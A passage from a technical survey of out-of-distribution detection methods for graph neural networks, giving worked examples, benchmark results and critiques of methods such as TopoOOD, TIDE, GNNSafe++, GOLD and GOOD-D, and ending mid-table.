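- The entropy term pushes the predictions for suspected OOD nodes towards equal probabilities.
- The discrepancy term rewards agreement between the scores in the two layers.

The consistency term matters most. On Amazon-Computers, adding it to the classification loss raised the AUROC of w from 56.9% to 90.0%. All three terms together gave 93.1%. Without the consistency term, the entropy term did not help (53.5%), because the scores it relies on were close to random.

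OODGAT also beat ordinary attention networks on harder graphs. On LastFM Asia, a social network, its AUROC was 93.4%, compared with 81.1% for the best ordinary attention network. But a higher AUROC did not always mean fewer false alarms at a strict threshold. On Amazon-Computers, the version that uses w flagged 45.2% of ID nodes when set to catch 95% of OOD nodes, slightly more than an ordinary attention network (42.9%).

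The method doesn't need OOD labels for training, but the training graph must contain unlabelled OOD nodes because the extra loss terms use them. Song and Wang also used a small validation set with known OOD nodes to choose settings and decide when to stop training. About half of the nodes in their main tests were OOD, which suits the consistency term because it treats nodes with above-average entropy as likely OOD. If only 1% of nodes were OOD, most nodes with above-average entropy would be ID, and the network might learn the wrong distinction.

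### Scoring disagreement among neighbours

TopoOOD, the detector of Bao and colleagues, looks for nodes whose surroundings contain conflicting logits. Its basic score is a local Dirichlet energy, which has nothing to do with the Dirichlet distribution and is also different from the energy score. For a node v, it is the sum over all links between nodes i and j in v's immediate neighbourhood of

‖zᵢ/√(1 + dᵢ) − zⱼ/√(1 + dⱼ)‖²,

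where z is a node's logit vector and d its number of links. TopoOOD then spreads these scores with the same averaging rule as GNNSafe.

Suppose node v has three neighbours that are not linked to one another, and every node has three links. If all four nodes have logits (4, 0), the basic score is 0. If v has logits (1, 0) and its neighbours have (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2), the score is (9 + 17 + 5)/4 = 7.75.

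Bao and colleagues prove that ID nodes have a lower score on average under four assumptions. Two of these are that ID nodes have more ID nodes around them than OOD nodes do, and that ID logits resemble one another more than OOD logits do. Both can fail:

- A tight cluster of OOD nodes with identical logits has a score near 0, so it looks ID.
- An ID node with logits (4, 0) whose three neighbours all have (0, 4) scores 24, although every node may belong to a known class. This is common in heterophilous graphs.

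Link counts affect the score even when the logits agree. If a node with one link connects to a hub with 99, and both have logits (4, 0), that link contributes 5.9. This sensitivity may help on Bao and colleagues' structural splits, because sorting nodes by structure usually changes their link counts, but it is a disadvantage if link counts vary widely among ID nodes.

On the arXiv dataset, TopoOOD had a reported AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 74.8% for GNNSafe++. At the usual threshold, it wrongly accepted 32.1% of OOD nodes, while GNNSafe++ accepted 77.4%. But GNNSafe++ did better when Bao and colleagues split Amazon-Photo by cliqueness, with an AUROC of 95.9% to TopoOOD's 93.6%.

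Bao and colleagues assume OOD examples are available for training in every scenario, and use them to lower ID scores and raise OOD scores. Their main results therefore reflect both the score and these examples. A user without OOD examples has much less reason to expect the same gains.

### Separating features, links and their combination

*What Information Matters?* presents TIDE, a method designed for graphs where features alone or links alone predict the class in training but not after a shift. If the links change but the features still resemble the training data, a classifier that relies mainly on features may remain confident.

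TIDE trains three networks at once. The main GNN sees features and links, a second network sees only features, and a third sees only links because every node has the same constant feature. Training has three parts:

1. An information bottleneck rewards each network for keeping information that predicts the label and penalizes it for keeping anything else about its input. For the main network's representation Z, the goal is to maximize I(Z; Y) − βI(X, A; Z), where mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
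2. An independence penalty discourages any relation between features and links that Z does not explain.
3. An overlap penalty discourages the three networks from storing the same information.

At test time, TIDE discards the two auxiliary networks and computes GNNSafe's propagated energy from the main one. It needs only ID data, and the extra computation happens during training.

The theory behind the three networks has a gap. It divides the information about the label into three parts,

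I(X, A; Y) = I(Z; Y) + I(X; Y | Z) + I(A; Y | Z),

on the assumption that features and links are independent given Z. That assumption is not sufficient. Suppose half of all accounts are old, half of all payments use a shared card, and the two are unrelated. A payment is fraudulent if exactly one of them applies. If Z contains no information, all three terms on the right are 0, because neither fact alone predicts fraud. Together they determine the label, so the left side is 1 bit. The missing term is I(X; A | Y, Z), which represents information available only from the combination. It vanishes if Z already captures everything about the label, as training encourages, but the equation does not hold in general.

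The experiments are better evidence for TIDE. The table gives AUROC as its training parts are added.

| Dataset | GNNSafe | Bottleneck | Bottleneck and independence | Full TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.20% | 95.18% | 95.23% | 95.58% |
| CiteSeer | 84.89% | 91.50% | 91.99% | 92.27% |
| PubMed | 93.82% | 96.58% | 96.94% | 97.35% |
| Twitch | 66.33% | 73.50% | 87.61% | 89.72% |
| arXiv | 70.58% | 72.15% | 72.68% | 72.72% |

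The bottleneck accounts for most of the gain in every test except Twitch, where the independence penalty added 14 points, perhaps because features and links are more closely related in Twitch than in the artificial tests. ID accuracy on Twitch fell from 70.8% to 68.6%. TIDE's Twitch result is also no better than the 90.0% that Yang and colleagues reported for NODESAFE, which needs no auxiliary networks.

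### Training with examples of OOD nodes

GNNSafe++ uses OOD examples to create the energy gap that ordinary training does not guarantee. This approach is called outlier exposure. Wu and colleagues add a margin loss to the classification loss, with E as the propagated energy:

L_margin = mean over ID nodes of max(0, E − t_in)² + mean over OOD examples of max(0, t_out − E)².

The limits satisfy t_in < t_out. If t_in is −5 and t_out is −1, an ID node with an energy of −4 adds a penalty of 1, and an OOD example at −3 adds 4. An ID node at −6 and an OOD example at 0 add nothing.

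The margin loss can also be used without propagation, so the effects of the two can be compared. These are AUROC values, with the Cora, Amazon-Photo and Coauthor-CS results averaged over three tests:

| Dataset | Energy | Energy with margin loss | GNNSafe | GNNSafe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | 51.24% | 84.50% | 66.82% | 95.36% |
| arXiv | 64.20% | 71.56% | 71.06% | 74.77% |
| Cora | 83.09% | 85.13% | 91.25% | 92.98% |
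| Amazon-Photo | 96.73% | 98.04% | 98.49% | 98.99% |
| Coauthor-CS | 96.64% | 98.17% | 98.82% | 99.28% |

Exposure helped GNNSafe by far the most on Twitch. On the other datasets it gained less than four points.

The exposure examples for Twitch are also unusually relevant, because they come from the English-language network, which differs from the German one in region, just as the test networks do. GNNSafe++ may therefore have learned what distinguishes the German network from those of other regions. That would help it detect another region, but would help little in detecting, for example, German players whose features have been corrupted.

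Even with these examples, the usual threshold wrongly accepted 44.1% of Spanish and 51.1% of French players, compared with 5.6% of Russian players. One similar network was therefore not enough to reliably detect all the others.

The shop could measure how well exposure works on an unrelated kind of fraud by leaving one known type out of training and tuning, then testing on it.

Exposure results can also be hard to reproduce. NODESAFE++, the version of NODESAFE that trains with OOD examples, has a published AUROC of 98.5% on Twitch, but the rerun in *What Information Matters?* obtained 76.8%.

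### Whether the two losses agree

A margin loss might improve detection at the expense of classification. Wu and colleagues' Proposition 3 claims that it cannot, because a network that minimizes the margin loss also minimizes the classification loss. We can check this on one ID node that belongs to the first of two classes, with t_in = −5:

| Logits | Energy | Classification loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
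| (6, 0) | −6.00 | 0.002 | 0 |
| (2, −4) | −2.00 | 0.002 | 8.99 |
| (0, 6) | −6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

The middle row is the top row with 4 subtracted from every logit. A shift like this can bring an accurately classified ID node below t_in, or an OOD example above t_out, without changing its prediction. Both losses can therefore be very small at once if the network can shift each node's logits as needed.

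The bottom row disproves the stronger claim, because the node is confidently misclassified even though its margin loss is at the minimum of 0. The reverse claim also fails, since the middle row shows that low classification loss does not imply low margin loss. The proposition supports training with both losses, but the margin loss cannot replace the classification loss.

A real network may not be able to shift every node's logits independently. If an ID node and an OOD example have the same final representation, they receive the same logits, and no shift can separate them. Training to separate them may then change representations that the classifier relies on. In practice, GNNSafe++'s ID accuracy changed little, from 70.4% to 70.2% on Twitch and from 53.4% to 53.5% on arXiv.

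### Generating OOD examples from ID data

GOLD is for users who have no OOD examples. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GOLD*, generate artificial ones in the embedding space, using only ID data:

1. Freeze the GNN and take the embeddings of ID nodes before its last layer.
2. Train a generator to imitate these embeddings. The generator can be a latent diffusion model, which turns random noise into an embedding step by step, or a variational autoencoder, which does so in one pass.
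3. Generate artificial embeddings and label them OOD.
4. Train the GNN and a small detector to lower the energy of real nodes and raise that of the artificial ones.
5. Return to step 1, so that the generator imitates the updated embeddings.

The repetition keeps the artificial examples close enough to the ID data to be informative. The table shows how the repetition, the detector and real OOD examples affect AUROC.

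| Version | Twitch | Cora | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator trained only once | 84.59% | 89.64% | 69.76% |
| No separate detector | 77.70% | 93.43% | 69.91% |
| Full GOLD | 99.46% | 95.84% | 73.90% |
| Real OOD examples instead | 97.58% | 95.59% | 78.90% |

Artificial examples did as well as real ones on Twitch and Cora. On arXiv, real papers from the years between the ID and test periods did five points better than artificial examples, as we would expect when the examples show the direction of the shift.

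The detector receives only a node's energy and returns a transformed energy, so two nodes with equal energies remain tied. If the transformed energy always rises with the original, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. At test time the detector can therefore improve the AUROC only by changing the order of nodes, for instance by treating both very low and very high energies as OOD. Training the detector also changes the GNN's embeddings, which may help indirectly.

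GOLD's performance depends heavily on which detection losses it uses. On Twitch, it reached an AUROC of 78.0% with only the margin loss. With only the loss that trains the detector to separate real from artificial nodes, the AUROC was 10.2%, which means the detector ranked most pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution nodes in the wrong order. With all three detection losses, it was 99.5%.

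Later results were also less favourable to GOLD. When *What Information Matters?* reran the methods, GOLD beat GNNSafe on Cora's held-out classes (95.4% against 93.2%) but did worse on PubMed, both with an artificial graph (88.0% against 92.5%) and with altered features (87.3% against 95.2%). GOLD's FPR95 on PubMed was much lower than GNNSafe's, but the two may not be comparable because, judging by GOLD's AUPR values, its code seems to treat OOD as the positive class.

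Training on arXiv took 245 seconds with the diffusion model and 85 with GNNSafe. The autoencoder took 81 seconds but reached an AUROC of only 71.5%. Scoring new nodes takes about as long as with GNNSafe because only training uses the generator.

### Using language models when nodes have text

If nodes have text, a language model can supply knowledge about topics absent from the training classes. LECT uses this knowledge to create training examples, and GLIP-OOD uses it to name possible unknown classes.

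LECT uses a language model to write texts for artificial OOD nodes, taking the surrounding nodes into account. It then trains the graph network with a contrastive loss that compares ID nodes with the artificial ones and pushes their energies apart. Unlike the random blends used in some benchmarks, the artificial nodes can have a coherent topic. LECT needs ID labels and texts, and its main extra computation is generating text for each artificial node.

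In GLIP-OOD, the language model reads some unlabelled texts and proposes class names. Suppose a node's scaled similarities are 3.0 to the known class "machine learning", 2.2 to the known class "databases" and 3.5 to the proposed class "neuroscience". Softmax gives the proposed class 53% of the probability, which can serve as the OOD score. The drawback is that the method needs a large pretrained model that suits both the graph and its texts.

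Both methods depend on how well the language model predicts the real shift. If it proposes neuroscience and the new papers are about music, the papers may not match any of the names well, but softmax must still divide all the probability among those names. Public citation networks may also be too easy a test, since the language model may have been trained on the same papers or others from the held-out fields. A company's internal documents would be a harder test.

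### Choosing by the data available

The table gives a starting point for each situation. It omits GKDE, which had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence only on Twitch, where its AUROC was still below 50%. Whichever method is chosen, plain energy and softmax confidence are worth running on the same test because they take almost no computation.

| Available labels | Available OOD examples | Text | Links | Method to try | Main reason for caution |
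|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID classes | None | Not needed | Homophilous | GNNSafe, then TIDE | TIDE trains two extra networks and gained little on arXiv |
| ID classes | None | Not needed | Heterophilous | DeGEM | Training requires repeated sampling |
| ID classes | None, but extreme features are likely | Not needed | Homophilous | GPN | High memory use and weak results on Coauthor-CS |
| ID classes | None, but time to tune a generator | Not needed | Homophilous | GOLD | Sensitive to its losses, with mixed results in a rerun |
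| ID classes, and a few OOD nodes for validation | Unlabelled, already in the training graph | Not needed | Homophilous | OODGAT | Tested with about half of the nodes OOD |
| ID classes | Known examples of the expected shift | Not needed | Homophilous | GNNSafe++ or TopoOOD | May miss a different kind of shift |
| ID classes | None | Needed | Check propagation before using it | LECT | Artificial texts may not resemble the real shift |
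| Class names only | None | Needed | Must suit the pretrained graph model | GLIP-OOD | Proposed names may miss the real unknown class |

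## Checking which shifts a detector responds to

A detector that does well on held-out classes may miss altered features or rewired links. Researchers can learn which changes it responds to by varying one property of a graph and holding the others fixed. Cai and colleagues did this with synthetic graphs in the 2026 version of their survey. All eight detectors they tested performed close to chance on three of the four shifts and weakly on the fourth.

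### Four shifts on synthetic graphs

Each graph has 1,200 nodes in three equal classes. A node has 12 links on average and 16 features:

xᵢ = 3e_c + rᵢv + εᵢ.

Here e_c is a direction that marks the node's class c, v is a direction common to all nodes, rᵢ is a random "role" of +1 or −1, and εᵢ is normally distributed noise. The noise has variance 1 in every direction except u₁, where it has variance 4. Neither u₁ nor a second direction, u₂, carries any information about the class.

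About 8 of a node's 12 neighbours share its class on the homophilic graphs, and about 2 do on the heterophilic graphs. On the neutral graphs about 4 do, the same as if nodes linked at random.

Cai and colleagues choose half of the test nodes at random as OOD and apply one of four shifts:

- Feature shift: the noise of the OOD nodes rotates by 45° in the plane of u₁ and u₂. This changes which features vary together, but not the links or the length of any feature vector.
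- Structural shift: repeated swaps exchange the endpoints of two edges. They favour links between equal roles wherever an edge touches an OOD node. Features, link counts, the number of edges between each pair of classes and the number of ID–OOD edges all stay the same.
- New classes: the class direction of each OOD node turns by 60° towards a new direction f_c. The node keeps its links.
- Combined shift: the feature and structural shifts affect the same nodes.

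Each level of homophily has ten datasets. Each dataset has separate ID graphs for training, validation and calibration, so the detectors use the test graph only for scoring.

### Results for eight detectors

On the feature, structural and combined shifts, average AUROC ranged from 48.9% to 51.5%, about the same range that chance alone would produce. With 600 ID and 600 OOD nodes, the AUROC of random scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points, or 0.5 points after averaging over ten datasets. Eight detectors, three shifts and three levels of homophily give 72 averages. If these were independent and every detector were guessing, the lowest and highest averages would typically be near 48.7% and 51.3%.

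The table gives each detector's FPR95, the share of new-class nodes that it wrongly accepted. Random guessing would score 95%. The results for new classes ranged more widely, from 45.1% to 63.6%, and the best came from plain energy on heterophilic graphs.

| Detector | Heterophilic | Neutral | Homophilic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.7% | 90.4% | 89.0% |
| Energy | 91.5% | 92.5% | 90.3% |
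| GNNSafe | 91.6% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
| NODESAFE | 92.5% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPN | 92.2% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| TIDE | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| DeGEM | 87.6% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| GOLD | 96.9% | 96.6% | 91.6% |

Softmax confidence, the simplest detector, did best on the neutral and homophilic graphs. DeGEM did best on the heterophilic ones, but its results had a standard deviation of almost eight points across datasets.

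The classifier mentioned earlier, with 98.4% ID accuracy but an AUROC of only 61.0% for softmax confidence, comes from the new-class test on homophilic graphs. Energy and GNNSafe used the same classifier and did no better, with AUROCs of 60.8% and 58.6%.

### A density model on raw features

Cai and colleagues compared the detectors with a much simpler score that ignores links. It fits one bell curve per class to the raw features of the ID training nodes, with a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, and scores a node by

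S(x) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σ),

where πₖ is the share of class k and μₖ is its mean. On the new classes this density score reached an AUROC of about 80% at every level of homophily. On neutral graphs it scored 79.5%, against 61.1% for GPN, which also estimates densities but does so in a learned embedding space. The raw features therefore contained far more evidence of the new classes than any of the eight detectors used.

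The comparison somewhat favours the density score, because the synthetic data, unlike word counts in a citation network, have almost exactly the form it assumes. Cora also has 1,433 features and, in the usual split, only 140 labelled papers, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix.

A second baseline measures a node's agreement with its neighbours by the mean inner product of its features with theirs, and flags values that are very high or very low for an ID node. It performed near chance on the structural shift, probably because sharing a class adds 9 to the inner product of two nodes while sharing a role adds only 1, which makes changes in role matching hard to detect.

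### How much there was to detect

An AUROC of 50% is a serious failure only if a better score was possible. Cai and colleagues describe three reference scores that use knowledge of the generator, and two weaker settings of each shift, but they report no results for either. Their formulas give some of the missing values, assuming that all the named directions are mutually orthogonal.

For the feature shift, the best possible score is the ratio of a node's likelihood under the rotated noise to its likelihood under the original noise. If the rotation angle is θ and k = 1 − cos 2θ, its AUROC is

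½ + (3/2) √(k / (9k + 32)).

For the new classes, suppose a detector knows each node's class direction before and after the turn. It then has to separate two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 6 sin(φ/2) apart, where φ is the angle of the turn. No detector with less information can do better. The last column of the table is an approximation for the density score.

| Shift | Angle | Upper limit on AUROC | Density score |
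|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 15° | 60% | 51% |
| Features | 30° | 68% | 52% |
| Features | 45° | 73% | 54% |
| New classes | 15° | 71% | 53% |
| New classes | 30° | 86% | 60% |
| New classes | 60° | 98% | 81% |

The approximation for new classes at 60° agrees well with the measured value of about 80%.

These limits make the detectors' failure on new classes look worse and their failure on the feature shift more understandable. At 60°, an AUROC of up to 98% was possible, and a simple density model came fairly close. The feature shift leaves most OOD nodes in regions where ID nodes are also common. Even a density model that used only u₁ and u₂ would reach just 56%, and a detector would need to know the direction of the rotation to do much better.

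Detection also depends heavily on the strength of the shift. At 15°, the density score would be barely better than chance on new classes, so a result for "new classes" means little without a measure of how much they differ from the known classes.

After the structural shift, OOD nodes share a role with more of their neighbours than ID nodes do. At the strongest setting, if the swaps continue until the graph settles, about 88% of an OOD node's neighbours share its role. The share for an ID node is about 69%, because half of its neighbours are OOD and rewiring affects those links as well. At the middle setting the shares are 73% for OOD nodes and 62% for ID nodes, and at the weakest they are 62% and 56%. But the detectors do not observe the roles directly, and the noise along v is as large as the role itself.

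### Why scores on Cora and Amazon-Photo exceed 90%

*G-OSR* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2025) reran existing detectors on held-out classes, using a common two-layer GCN and five runs each. Its AUROCs on Cora and Amazon-Photo are close to those published earlier, so the high published scores are not a reporting error. Mahalanobis distance, in the last row, measures how far a node's learned representation lies from the class means, relative to the spread of the data.

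| Detector | Cora | Amazon-Photo | Coauthor-CS | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.13% | 93.65% | 93.89% | 68.63% |
| Energy | 91.29% | 93.79% | 94.68% | 64.75% |
| GNNSafe | 92.07% | 97.32% | 97.81% | 59.81% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.45% | 74.29% | 85.16% | 56.94% |

The conflict must therefore come from the tests, most likely from where the OOD nodes are in each graph. Papers from a held-out field mostly cite one another, so an OOD paper has mostly OOD neighbours. In the synthetic graphs, the OOD nodes are scattered at random, so both ID and OOD nodes have about six OOD neighbours out of twelve.

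A new-class node has a component of 2.6 along the new directions, while ID nodes average 0. Plain averaging over a node and its 12 neighbours reduces the difference between the two groups to 2.6/13, or 0.2. If 90% of each node's neighbours came from its own group, the difference would still be 2.1.

Amazon-Photo supports this explanation. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) lists 7,650 nodes and 238,162 edges for this graph, or about 31 links per node if it counts each link in both directions. Averaging over that many neighbours should dilute a node's own features even more than in the synthetic graphs, but detection still works well, presumably because the neighbours are OOD too.

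Random placement also explains why homophily made so little difference in the synthetic results. Varying homophily changed how often classes mix, but not how often ID and OOD nodes do. Propagation therefore had no clusters of OOD nodes to benefit from, and on neutral graphs it lowered the energy score's AUROC on new classes from 59.9% to 57.5%. Moving the same OOD nodes into clusters would test this explanation directly.

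The other common tests on Cora and Amazon-Photo are easier because they give detectors extra clues. An artificial graph lacks hubs, and blended features have shorter vectors. The synthetic shifts of Cai and colleagues remove these clues, since their rewiring preserves link counts and their rotation preserves vector length. The easier tests remain standard, and *What Information Matters?* still used them in 2026. *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models* notes that no established benchmark models real shifts among nodes.

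### Limits of the synthetic benchmark

The feature shift does not change the probability of each class given the node features. An ideal classifier would ignore u₁ and u₂, so the rotation would not change its logits or any score based on them. That is the right outcome for a user who wants to reject only the nodes that the classifier cannot handle, but a failure for a user who wants to detect any change in the data.

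The rewiring is also unusually subtle. A real change in buying habits would probably alter link counts or the number of edges between classes, so a detector that misses the synthetic rewiring might still catch the real change. The new classes are also unusual, because they have new features but link to other nodes exactly as the old classes do.

All the printed results use 50% OOD nodes, although the design also includes 10%. The graphs have almost no hubs, and their features are close to normally distributed. The results for TIDE, DeGEM and GOLD come from variants of their released code, so careful tuning might improve them. The benchmark is good evidence that these detectors can miss shifts, but it gives little indication of how often they would do so on real graphs.

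### Reruns on real graphs

Independent reruns also show that the ranking of detectors depends on the test. Dong and colleagues found that GNNSafe did worse than both energy and softmax confidence on arXiv with 20 of the 40 subject areas held out. They also varied the number of known classes in CoraFull, a larger citation network with 70 classes. With five known classes, softmax confidence reached 97.9% and GNNSafe 89.4%. With 40, softmax confidence fell to 82.2% and GNNSafe rose to 90.8%.

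Dong and colleagues also tried six graph anomaly detectors, which look for nodes with unusual links or attributes. They scored between 48% and 58% on Cora's held-out classes. This is not surprising, because a paper from a new field can be otherwise ordinary.

Some of the reruns need checking. ODIN's AUROC on CiteSeer was 13.9%, which means it ranked most pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in reverse. Softmax confidence reached 86.1% on the same data, so an error in ODIN's settings or in the sign of its score is more likely than a real effect.

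Classification accuracy also depends on the type of shift. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compared methods under shifts in link count, time, molecular scaffold and the set of entities. The methods' rankings changed with the shift, and the paper recommends choosing a model for the shift the user expects. In *Breaking One-Size-Fits-All*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this choice with a detector that learns the curvature of its embedding space, reasoning that different shifts have different geometry. They report better results than existing methods, but Cai and colleagues did not include the detector in their benchmark.

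### Five checks to run

A user can apply the same approach to any detector, given some real or constructed OOD nodes.

The first check is the unshifted control described earlier, in which the "OOD" nodes go through the same processing at zero strength. With 600 nodes in each group, the AUROC should usually fall between about 47% and 53%. A higher value may mean that the detector is responding to a side effect of the processing, such as rescaled features in every node it handles.

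The next step is to fit the density model to the raw ID features and score the same test nodes. If there are many features, this step starts by reducing them to a few dozen combinations. If the density model's AUROC is well above the detector's, the network has discarded useful information, as in the synthetic new-class test. If the two are about equal, the test gives no evidence that using the links helps. If the density model's AUROC is close to 100%, the test is probably too easy, and a trivial property such as vector length may be enough to identify the OOD nodes.

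The third check compares the same trained model's scores with and without propagation. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on eleven text-rich networks. Averaged over types of shift, propagation raised the energy score's AUROC on six networks and lowered it on five, including all four shopping networks. On one of these, Bookhis, AUROC fell from 74.0% to 57.3%. Their own detector, TNT-OOD, reached 88.5% on Bookhis without propagation and 75.4% with it. Such a drop suggests ID–OOD mixing or dominant hubs.

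To check whether a detector responds to anything besides node degree (the number of links a node has), one can sort the nodes into groups by degree and compute the AUROC within each group. Suppose 80% of ID nodes have many links, 80% of OOD nodes have few, and a detector gives every node with few links the same high score and every other node the same low score. An OOD node then outranks an ID node in 64% of pairs and ties with it in 32%. The overall AUROC, which counts ties as half, is therefore 80%, but among nodes with similar numbers of links it is 50%. If the AUROC drops only among nodes with many links, averaging over neighbors is probably masking the nodes' own features.

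A final check is to group the OOD nodes by the share of their neighbours that are OOD, and compare each group with all the ID nodes. For example, a detector might have an AUROC of 97% on fraudulent payments that belong to rings and 45% on isolated thefts. If 80% of fraudulent payments belong to rings, the overall AUROC is 87%, which hides the worse-than-chance result on isolated thefts. ID nodes need the same grouping, to compare the share of each group flagged at the chosen threshold. If that share rises with the number of OOD neighbours, the detector is flagging legitimate payments because of the fraud around them.

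## Detecting whole graphs that are out of distribution

A laboratory that screens molecules needs one score per molecule rather than one per atom. Molecules do not link to one another, so there is no score propagation or ID–OOD mixing between them. But pooling the atoms into one vector can hide a small novel part. The training graphs also often lack class labels, and without a classifier there are no logits for computing an energy score.

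Suppose one number in an atom's representation is 1 for ordinary atoms and 2 for atoms in an unfamiliar chemical group. If three of a molecule's 30 atoms belong to such a group, the mean over the atoms is 1.1 instead of 1, a difference that ordinary variation between molecules could easily exceed. The sum is 33, the same as for an ordinary molecule with 33 atoms. The maximum is 2, which reveals the group, but it would also be 2 if only one atom were unusual.

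Cai and colleagues describe two detectors meant to keep such parts from being missed. SGOOD encodes both the original graph and a second one whose nodes are substructures, so the unfamiliar group might count as one part in six rather than three atoms in 30. KEGOD's score is the disagreement between a GNN and a graph kernel, a similarity measure that typically compares counts of small patterns.

### GOOD-D: agreement between two views

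Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023) train their detector, GOOD-D, only on unlabelled ID graphs. It describes each graph in two ways and learns to make the descriptions agree. The agreement should be weaker on an OOD graph.

1. Build two views with the same links. The feature view keeps the original node features. The structure view replaces them with the node's number of links and the probabilities that a random walker returns to the node after one step, two steps and so on.
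2. Run a separate GNN on each view, and sum the node representations to get one vector per graph and view.
3. At the node level, train each node's representation in one view to resemble its own representation in the other view more than those of the graph's other nodes.
4. At the graph level, do the same for whole graphs, using the other graphs in the training batch for comparison.
5. At the group level, sort the graphs into clusters, and train each graph to resemble the centre of its own cluster more than the other centres.
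6. To score a new graph, compute its loss at each level, subtract the mean loss of the training graphs, divide by their standard deviation, and add up the three results.

The loss at the node and graph levels is

ℓ = −log [exp(s/τ) / Σₖ exp(tₖ/τ)],

where s is the cosine similarity between the two views of an item, tₖ is its similarity to the kth other item, and τ is a temperature. Take τ = 0.2 and two other graphs for comparison. An ID graph with s = 0.9 and both t = 0.1 has a loss of −3.3. An OOD graph with s = 0.4 and both t = 0.3 has a loss of 0.2. If the training graphs have a mean loss of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, the graph-level scores are −0.3 and 3.2.

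Many contrastive methods compare a graph with a randomly edited copy. Liu and colleagues avoid random edits because an edited molecule may be a different compound, and a network that learns to treat the two alike becomes less sensitive to OOD molecules.

The tests of GOOD-D used ten pairs of datasets: eight of molecules, one of proteins and one of social networks. For each pair, training used 90% of the ID dataset, and the test set combined the other 10% with an equal number of graphs from the OOD dataset. The table gives the AUROC of GOOD-D, the best of six kernel detectors on each pair, and GraphCL scored by Mahalanobis distance. GraphCL is a contrastive encoder that, unlike GOOD-D, uses edited copies of graphs.

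| ID dataset → OOD dataset | Best kernel detector | GraphCL | GOOD-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZR → COX2 | 51.5% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| PTC-MR → MUTAG | 54.3% | 73.0% | 81.2% |
| AIDS → DHFR | 51.1% | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| ENZYMES → PROTEINS | 52.7% | 52.9% | 61.8% |
| IMDB-M → IMDB-B | 52.3% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
| Tox21 → SIDER | 51.9% | 58.3% | 66.5% |
| FreeSolv → ToxCast | 52.6% | 60.3% | 80.1% |
| BBBP → BACE | 53.1% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
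| ClinTox → LIPO | 51.3% | 51.6% | 69.2% |
| Esol → MUV | 51.3% | 78.7% | 91.5% |

GOOD-D averages 80.7%, compared with 70.7% for GraphCL. A simpler version of GOOD-D that adds the three losses without adjusting their weights averages 78.7%, so most of the advantage comes from the contrasts rather than the weighting.

Some of these differences are uncertain because the test sets are small. PTC-MR → MUTAG has only 35 graphs of each kind, so a single AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about five points.

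### GraphDE: inferring where a graph came from

GraphDE, a 2022 method, treats the source of each graph as a hidden variable with two values, ID and outlier. It learns a structure model with one component for each source. If ρ is the prior probability that a graph is an outlier, Bayes' rule gives

P(outlier | A, X) = ρ p_out / (ρ p_out + (1 − ρ) p_in),

where p_out and p_in are the probabilities of the graph under the two components. If ρ is 10% and the graph is five times as probable under the outlier component, the result is 0.5/1.4, or 36%.

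During training, GraphDE also uses class labels to infer each graph's source, and it gives suspected outliers less weight. This suits a training set that already contains some irrelevant graphs. If the training set is clean, the outlier component has no real examples to learn from, so detection depends on how that component happens to behave.

### AAGOD and DGP: reweighting the edges

AAGOD keeps a pretrained encoder fixed and changes its input instead. It learns weights for each graph's edges, using only ID graphs, so that patterns typical of ID data have a stronger effect on the representation. Its 2026 successor, Disentangled Graph Prompting (DGP), learns two sets of weights and uses class labels to separate their roles. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, describe these steps:

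1. Pretrain an encoder without labels and freeze it.
2. For each existing edge, feed the encoder's representations of its two ends into a small network, which returns a weight. A second network returns another weight for the same edge.
3. Train the first network so that a classifier can identify the graph's class from the reweighted graph.
4. Train the second so that the classifier gives every class the same probability. This version should keep only what all ID classes have in common.
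5. At test time, discard the classifier, encode both versions, and combine their Mahalanobis distances from the training data.

Another loss is meant to rule out trivial solutions, such as a large weight on every edge. Yang and colleagues say it pushes the reweighted graphs away from the originals. But their formula instead rewards ID graphs for lying close to the centre of their cluster, which is what the final score measures.

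On the same ten pairs, DGP averages 87.0% with a GraphCL encoder and 86.5% with SimGRACE, which perturbs the encoder's weights instead of the graph. SEGO, the best earlier method in the comparison, adds a tree-shaped summary of each graph to the views used in contrastive training and averages 84.5%. Most of the GraphCL version's lead comes from Tox21 → SIDER, where it scores 86.0% against SEGO's 66.7%. Over the other nine pairs, its lead averages 0.7 points.

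The comparison also favours DGP because it uses class labels for the ID graphs, which GOOD-D and SEGO do not need, and because its validation set contains OOD graphs. The results are good evidence that labels and a pretrained encoder can help, but weaker evidence that reweighting edges is the best way to use them. AAGOD averages 79.0% with GraphCL and 75.8% with SimGRACE. Fine-tuning the same two encoders gives 77.6% and 76.8%, so AAGOD's reweighting has no consistent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

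### UB-GOLD: 18 methods on 35 datasets

A detector of abnormal graphs and a detector of OOD graphs both learn from one collection and flag what doesn't fit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore test both kinds together in a benchmark called UB-GOLD. It has four scenarios:

- Intrinsic anomalies: four datasets of molecules, some of which have unexpected biological activity.
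- Class-based anomalies: 11 datasets in which one class, usually the smallest, is missing from training.
- Shift between datasets: the ten pairs above.
- Shift within a dataset: ten splits of molecules by size, scaffold or protein target.

The table gives each method's average AUROC over all 35 datasets, with its average rank in brackets. WL and PK are graph kernels, and GCL and IG are the contrastive encoders GraphCL and InfoGraph. SVM is the one-class support vector machine and iF is the isolation forest, both conventional outlier detectors.

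| Type of method | Average AUROC (average rank) |
|---|---|
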